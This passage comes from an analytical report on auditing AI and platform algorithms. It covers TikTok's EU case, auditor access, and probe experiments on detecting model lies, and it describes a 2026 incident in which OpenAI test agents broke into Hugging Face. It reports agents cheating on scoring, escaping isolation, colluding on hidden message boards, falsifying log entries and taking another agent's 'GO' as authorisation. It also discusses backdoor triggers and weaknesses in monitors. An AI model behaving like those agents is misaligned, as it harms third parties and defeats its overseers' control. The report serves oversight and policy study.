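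TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right, because the Commission has published only a summary of its reasoning and is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests. TikTok, however, can examine the evidence and challenge it. Showing that a feed repeats itself is also easier than showing that the repetition made people ill. Officials said they had concentrated on mental health because it had the strongest evidence, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure"*, a Romanian account of POLITICO's reporting.

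The Act requires TikTok to offer a feed without personal recommendations, but Mediafax adds that only 0.2% of users choose it, so the option protects very few people. Perhaps most prefer the personalised feed, or perhaps few know that there is another.

A final decision may take a long time. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok more than two years before these findings, and it must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. Mediafax reports that this was the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules and that it had not yet fined the company. TikTok could avoid a fine by proposing changes that the Commission accepts. In December 2025, it ended a case about advertising by making binding commitments.

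### Paperwork and usable records

Critics of compulsory audits say they mostly certify paperwork. Raji and colleagues warn that when the standard is vague, an audit can become a rubber stamp. They recommend asking whether a platform breaks a particular rule, such as one in housing law, instead of whether it is biased.

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment illustrates the critics' concern. TikTok acknowledged that watching similar videos repeatedly could harm people even if every video followed its rules. But it gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and contact between users, and rated the remaining risk "Medium". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported this rating with figures on the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion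 deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removals cannot show whether it works. TikTok also counted how many people used its controls but did not measure whether their feeds changed.

An auditor could confirm that this assessment existed, covered the required topics and contained accurate figures without learning how often a user sees one sad video after another.

Better evidence may have been available. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg. According to the review, the company had kept about 10% of users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group had included a 16-year-old American who killed himself in 2022. If TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing their feeds with everyone else's would directly test whether the changes worked. An auditor with the right to see internal experiments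 could have asked for that comparison.

Defenders of audits reply that even a weak report creates a record regulators can use later. The Commission noted that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, which makes it hard for the company to claim it did not know about them. Reports can also preserve evidence from outsiders. Meta's 2026 assessment includes findings by Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, about nearly 60 fraudulent pages that had bought more than 570 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Almost half of the advertisements ran for four hours or less to avoid detection.

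The TikTok case suggests that the records reveal more about what a company knew than about how its system behaves. The Commission had to spend two and a half years developing its own tools because TikTok's reports did not contain the measurements it needed.

A regulator could make the reports more useful by specifying the measurement, as New York City does with the impact ratio. It might require every video platform to report how many accounts received ten or more videos on the same sensitive theme within an hour, using the same definition each year. The regulator could then repeat the count on a random sample of accounts. The drawback is that platforms would have a reason to improve that figure in particular, for example by stopping a feed after nine such videos and starting it again an hour later.

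## How much access an auditor needs

A regulator can count how often a video feed repeats a theme by looking only at what users see. To find out why the feed repeats it, the regulator may need the ranking software, the data behind that software or the company's own experiments, which companies are reluctant to hand over.

They say an auditor could leak trade secrets or users' personal data. Access to the most capable AI models also creates a security risk, because anyone who obtained a copy of the parameters could run the model without the developer's safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) raises this problem even for auditors inside the company.

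In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest motives for limiting access that companies are less likely to mention. An auditor may find poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or get it sued. The paper also reports that in 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google lobbied it, claiming that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

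### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose someone has trained a language model to misbehave whenever a message contains a particular three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, and an auditor testing a million a second would need about four years to try them all.

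With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, then follow the changes that push the model towards failure. This is usually much faster than guessing, though it isn't guaranteed to find the phrase that causes the failure. An auditor without this access can partly make up for it by developing white-box attacks on models whose parameters are public, then trying them on the closed model. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models began this way.

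White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples has almost entirely undone the safety measures in some language models. An auditor who does this may find abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

Another of their examples concerns a language model that might pander to users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare its replies to self-described conservatives with its replies to self-described liberals. With white-box access, the auditor can also try to train a classifier on the model's internal activations to distinguish the two groups. If no classifier can do so, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. Auditors will seldom get this result, though, because a model that follows conversations well will usually retain what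 the user said. A successful classifier shows that the model has the information, but not that the information affects its replies.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor who learns that a company trained its model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, for example, has a better idea of which biases to test for. Help from the company's engineers can also be useful. After the research organisation METR tested Anthropic's models, Anthropic said that, had it known more about the method, it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour. But a company that helps design a test can also influence the result.

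Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add governance records and staff interviews to the access an auditor needs. They argue that risk depends on how a company makes decisions and protects its systems as well as its models, and that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally. Robodebt supports this view, since examining the software could not have shown who knew that averaging might be unlawful. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats interviews, walkthroughs and incident records as essential for learning whether safeguards work in practice.

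Some objections to white-box access concern its usefulness. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could yet explain in detail how the leading models worked, and seeing billions of parameters is of limited help to an auditor who cannot interpret them. Many audits, such as DWP's check of its benefit model, also examine only outputs. Casper and colleagues mostly survey techniques, so they do not measure how much more an auditor would find in the same audit with deeper access.

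*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which one team had a language model's parameters and training data, while another could only send it queries. Only the first team discovered the model's hidden objective. Because that team had both the parameters and the data, the exercise cannot show which made the difference.

### Exchanging access for queries and computing

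Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to compare the value of access with that of two other resources, the number of queries and the amount of computing. Instead of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network they trained to do one audit task.

The probe received access to the audited model in steps. At first it received only the model's answer, then also the numerical score or probabilities behind the answer. Further steps added the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The measure of computing was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

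The researchers trained probes 64 times at each combination of the three resources, making different random choices each time, and tested them on cases not used in training. They drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits.

Suppose an auditor who sees only outputs needs 100 queries to reach a given accuracy, and one who also sees a hidden layer needs 40. Seeing the layer then saves 60 queries. If the second auditor still needed 100, seeing the layer would save none.

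### Estimating a gap between groups

In the simplest task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. To produce a wide range of gaps between groups, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The probe received 4 to 100 queries for each estimate, half from each group.

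For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

It is easy to see why queries matter. Suppose a model approves about half the people in each group, and an auditor subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. With n queries split evenly, the standard error is

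√[0.25 ÷ (n/2) + 0.25 ÷ (n/2)] = 1 ÷ √n

That is 0.5 with four queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.02 with 2,500. Seeing the hidden layers adds little because the gap depends only on the outputs.

The benefit of computing probably comes more from how the researchers designed the probes. An auditor could compare two averages with a calculator, but in the version the researchers report most fully, a probe with 100 queries received 5,450 numbers and had to learn how to calculate the gap from them. The smallest probes had only one or two units in each layer to do this.

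### Detecting altered evidence

Auditors often rely on the operator to run their queries and report the results, so a dishonest operator could alter them. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect when a reported response did not belong to the auditor's query. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers and used between 1 and 1,400 queries per model.

They scored the probes by AUC, the measure researchers used for the Epic sepsis model. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no answer stayed at an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had. Seeing the model's numerical score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05.

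Even with these gains, the average AUC was only about 0.69, although that average includes probes trained with a single query per model. Adding queries improved results up to about 100, but larger probes rarely helped.

A yes or no could answer almost any query, whereas the layers near the input probably retain more information about the input. An operator might also fabricate the internal data, which the experiment did not test. Goyal and colleagues expect fabrication to be harder, but an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

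Auditors sometimes have a cheaper way to catch an operator who alters evidence. They can repeat their audit queries through the product as ordinary customers would and compare the answers, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings that auditors there had taken. This requires no internal access, but it works only for systems that outsiders can use.

### Detecting lies by language models

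The remaining task used four language models, made by Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). Their parameters are public and number between 24 billion and 72 billion. Goyal and colleagues took transcripts from an existing dataset in which users asked whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

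The table gives the average AUC across the four models for the largest probes. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer made a large difference, but adding deeper layers helped little. On average, probes given that one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. For Mistral's model, however, the extra transcripts made up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes.

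This experiment probably underestimates what an auditor can learn from text. The probe used a compressed count of the words in each reply and had no reference source for checking the answers. A person with an encyclopaedia could have caught nearly all these lies by looking up the answers. Access to hidden layers should be more valuable when the auditor cannot check the model's answers.

The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lies that had not been in the training data. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The effect of access depended on the lie and the model:

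- Some lies were wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who had said they meant to do harm. With word probabilities, the AUC was 0.57 for Llama and 0.56 for Mistral. Adding the hidden layers lowered it to 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing.
- In others, the model denied knowing an answer that it gave in neutral conditions. Going from the reply text to full access raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 for Llama.
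- In a game where models misdescribed their own character, full access raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama and from 0.65 to 0.79 for Gemma.

Training on more transcripts also made probes with hidden layers slightly worse on average at detecting unfamiliar lies, although it helped in four of the 11 combinations of model and test set. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes fitted the lies in their training data too closely, and may partly have learned to recognise that a model had been told to lie. An auditor who tested a detector only on familiar lies would trust it far too much.

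As with sepsis alerts, most warnings would be false if lies were rare. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, only about one in 54 flagged replies would be a lie. Goyal and colleagues trained on transcripts in which roughly half the replies were lies.

### Applying the results to real audits

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, each using five pieces of information about a case, compared with 315 for Rotterdam's fraud model. The language models were much larger, but the researchers tested them on only one kind of audit, with ready-made transcripts.

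A probe is also an imperfect stand-in for an auditor. It cannot read a company's documents or choose its next question based on the last answer. But researchers trained the probes for the small classifiers on more than 1,000 similar models for which they knew the right answers. An auditor examining one bank's lending model would have no comparable set of examples.

Goyal and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But an auditor who trained one probe would usually do a little worse than their contour charts suggest, since the charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by test score. For Mistral's replies, small probes using text alone and 3,000 transcripts averaged an AUC of 0.78, and the best reached 0.81.

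In the experiments, extra access soon stopped helping, but this finding applies only to reading more hidden layers. The experiments did not test fine-tuning, searches for inputs that make a model fail, or access to training data and documents, so they do not refute Casper and colleagues.

Regulators should decide how much access an auditor needs separately for each kind of audit. For a measure like New York's impact ratio, a regulator could reasonably let a company keep its code secret in return for more data on the tool's results. The regulator should be much less willing to agree to this if it suspects the company of altering those results.

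Allowing more queries can also expose secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to work out features of a model, extract some of its training data and train imitations of it. An operator that offers queries in place of internal access may therefore still need to limit who can send them and how those people can use the answers.

### Letting auditors in without giving secrets away

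One way to protect a model is to keep it on the company's servers and let auditors analyse it remotely. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if auditors can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the parameters. In a variant, the company gives auditors a mock model and mock data. The auditors use these to write their tests, then submit them to be run on the real system.

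It is hard to decide which results can safely leave the server. A few of a model's parameters may reveal very little, but some combinations of parameters and activations could let someone reconstruct much more. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a company objects to a request. Remote access also leaves the company in control of the computers, so an auditor who suspects tampering would need a way to confirm that the analysis ran on the right model.

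Auditors can instead work in a secure room at the company, where they can use the full system under supervision. This is more flexible than a remote connection but costs more, because the auditors have to be there in person. In-person inspection can be done on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

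Confidentiality agreements and penalties for breaking them can protect what auditors learn, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors. But a company chooses its employees and can dismiss them, so it may reasonably worry more about auditors a regulator has chosen.

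Not everyone on an audit team needs to see everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. They would have to trust the summary, which seems unwise if the company controls the system that writes it.

Secrecy can also prevent the public from judging the audit, as it did when the Independent Monitoring Authority examined DWP's benefit model. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

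Published reports can at least state what the auditors were able to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

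## What carries over to frontier AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it take actions, such as running a command, and read the results before choosing its next action. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

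OpenAI then let three outsiders study what the agents had done. Their investigation is a useful test of how well methods developed for trading firms, government departments and cars work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

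They agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how the agents reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed, a question OpenAI added.

The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems until 19 July.

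The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

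About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. OpenAI had never included that check in its version of the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

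OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it supplied 1,196, picked by a simpler search for contact with the message board. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit, so the report would probably have been less accurate if the investigation had ended on schedule.

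### How frontier models differ from earlier systems

Researchers could test the Epic sepsis model by comparing its alerts with diagnoses, because it had one task. A general-purpose model may write software and negotiate contracts, so no single outcome shows whether it is working properly.

Gardhouse and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, another AI developer, which had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first at Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console, so its results at Anthropic were a poor guide to its performance there.

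Developers often use test scores in place of real outcomes, but the scores can mislead. In OpenAI's test, a high score would have suggested great skill at exploiting software, even though many agents had found another way to the answers.

The models also change often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major releases arrive roughly every 110 days, so about three would follow within a year of an audit. The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence than it would be for simpler software.

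### Records that agents can alter

Traders cannot edit the exchange records that investigators used to reconstruct the Flash Crash. AI companies can keep similar records of each agent's actions and the text of its reasoning. METR used such records to trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. After tracing 100 random messages, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of activity on the main message board.

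But an agent, unlike a fraud model, may be able to interfere with the evidence about itself. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and METR saw no agent succeed in editing a log afterwards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise says that no observed attempt affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. METR could not rule out tampering that left no trace, but thought it unlikely because it would have expected to find some partly successful attempts too.

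A company can reduce this risk by storing the records where its agents can't access them and by copying them quickly. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems that they could feasibly have changed it.

The amount of material is a harder problem. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 133 hours to finish a two-million-word transcript, and more than 80 years of full-time work to finish 1,300 of them. METR's investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though other copies of that model had joined the attack.

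These AI readers made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing. METR found no sign that the readers had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. Using another developer's model as a second reader might help, though the two models could still make the same mistakes.

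Even perfect records of what happened in July would not explain why training produced agents that behaved this way. METR had already called for investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Automatic limits

Knight Capital's staff had no instructions on when to disconnect their faulty router, whereas the pause that interrupted the Flash Crash was automatic. OpenAI is moving towards automatic stops. Under the plan in its technical report, the most severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds, and it eventually aims to make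 shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

The argument for setting triggers in advance is that warnings are usually ambiguous when they arrive, and the people running a test have reasons to finish it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the messages were. Staff repaired the service and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on these and other signs.

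If OpenAI had already required tests to stop when agents made unauthorised contact with each other, nobody would have needed to work out what the contact meant. Its new plan lists such contact as a possible trigger, along with attempts to get past the limits of a test or another company's security.

Thirty minutes may still be too long, because the agents posted an average of about 270 messages and files every half hour from the first message to the end of 13 July. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours.

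A faster trigger would have to be very accurate, and the comparison with markets is weakest on this point. An exchange watches a price, a single number with a clear meaning. A monitor for AI agents has to classify a series of actions as dangerous or harmless, and in a hacking test even permitted actions look like an attack. If a company ran 10,000 agents a day and one was dangerous, a monitor that wrongly stopped 0.5% of the harmless ones would cause about 50 needless stops a day, and staff would soon want to make it less strict.

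OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, its monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so its estimate may be a poor guide to how well the monitor would catch the next incident, which could look quite different. In October, METR reported that two outside researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

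Agents might also learn to avoid a trigger. The agents in July spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist, so agents would probably put similar effort into getting past a real one.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

American regulators require companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. The law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation.

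Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, was the first to disclose it publicly, on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

A more useful rule would cover near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. Waymo found its school-bus fault through near misses. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a near miss to report in late May, and other developers might have checked their own tests. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

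Such a rule would depend on companies noticing what their agents do. A developer that monitored every test could look more dangerous than one that monitored few, as with Tesla's crash reports. Companies would need to report how many agents they had run and what share they had monitored. Regulators would also need a way to check this information, since Cruise left the most important fact out of its first reports.

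### Who chooses the auditor

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when they were assigned at random, paid centrally and had their work rechecked. OpenAI, by contrast, chose its own investigators, set the dates they could examine and could cut text they wrote.

METR says its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has after a crash, required by law if necessary for incidents above a set level of severity.

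Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for factories because few people can audit AI systems. If only three organisations were qualified, each developer would keep getting the same ones, and they might grow lenient.

Rechecking would also be difficult because nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a model that it has encrypted, whereas an engineer can measure soot from the same chimney again. OpenAI could keep a secured copy for approved auditors to test, but this would mean keeping a dangerous system in working order.

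Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff, could solve a different problem, which is that investigators arrive after the event. The investigators who came to OpenAI at the end of July could only reconstruct what had happened, but an evaluator already working there in May might have seen the first message boards. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier that year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

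Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who are more independent but have less access. A regulator could use both and have the outside auditors repeat some of the embedded evaluators' work. An embedded evaluator's independence will depend heavily on who can dismiss them and whether they can publish without the company's consent.

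### Groups of agents

AI agents can together cause problems that none of them would cause alone, as the two bookshops' pricing programs did. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. An auditor who tested the first agent alone might have seen it stop and concluded that it was safe.

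Auditors therefore need to test agents in groups, as Calvano and colleagues suggest for pricing programs. But the number of possible groups is enormous, and a company can test only with agents it has access to.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Each successive setting leaves more failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

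The July agents all belonged to one company, which made this the easiest of the three to oversee, but their activity still went undetected for days. Agents from different companies would leave their records in different places. American regulators took years to build a combined record of share orders, even though they had legal authority over the exchanges. An overseer on the open internet would first have to establish who each agent belonged to, and Reid and colleagues say standards for identifying agents are still missing.

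*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes several layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents deal with each other, safeguards on each agent, monitoring of the whole group, and regulation. One of the market rules would keep agents off the open internet and require people to check the agents' output before it affects anything outside.

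They acknowledge that layers work well only if their failures are largely unrelated. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both layers, but if both miss the same attacks, 10% do. Agents that share discoveries make the 10% outcome more likely, because an agent that gets past a barrier can tell the others how. This happened in July, although OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents isolated.

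### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular outside audits of the leading AI companies, to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. The table sets out their proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
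| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The METR investigation is hard to place on this scale because it used detailed internal records that auditors seldom see but could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or repairs. It therefore falls well short of the company-wide view required for AAL-2.

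Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review, and automated checks would run between reviews. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and industry, and use standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient firm. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

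The proposal is weakest on who should pay for audits. It calls for urgent study of alternatives to having the company pay but does not settle on one, despite the evidence from Gujarat. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from an audit requirement.

A company could agree to such audits voluntarily, and the paper suggests that governments encourage this by requiring audits of the AI they buy. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues listed New York City, California and the European Union among the places with recent laws on audits or related assessments. They described federal audit requirements for frontier companies as proposals.

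### Internal audit and the case against more regulation

Companies can also examine themselves more rigorously through internal audit. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues that internal auditors can get deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

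The paper compares audits of models, the systems around them and the company's decision-making. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and can delay releases.

An audit of decision-making might have helped OpenAI. An internal auditor could have asked whether a warning that one team noticed would reach someone with the authority to stop a test. METR's agreement did not cover that question.

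In-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders but are less independent. The paper favours having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. But internal reviews at Knight Capital did not find that its controls were inadequate, and an internal auditor also needs a board that wants to hear bad news.

Opponents of more regulation can point out that governments lack the necessary expertise. Gardhouse and colleagues, who favour stronger oversight, say that governments struggle to pay for the technical knowledge needed to oversee AI agents. They also show that rules can quickly become outdated. The European Union wrote its AI Act before agents were in wide use, and assumed that a system has clear limits, fairly stable risks and an easily defined role for each company. An agent that chooses its own tools and works with other companies' agents may not fit any of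 these assumptions.

These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical rules, but weaker reasons to oppose a duty to keep records or report incidents. For example, the American crash-reporting order requires Waymo to report crashes without specifying how it must write its software.

Candour is harder to secure. A company that expects punishment may look less hard for faults and keep outsiders away, and METR worried that even its own report might have that effect. Voluntary access also discourages candour, because investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their findings. Lawmakers could require companies to report incidents and bar prosecutors from using the reports. That would encourage honesty but could make serious misconduct harder to punish, as in the Robodebt case.
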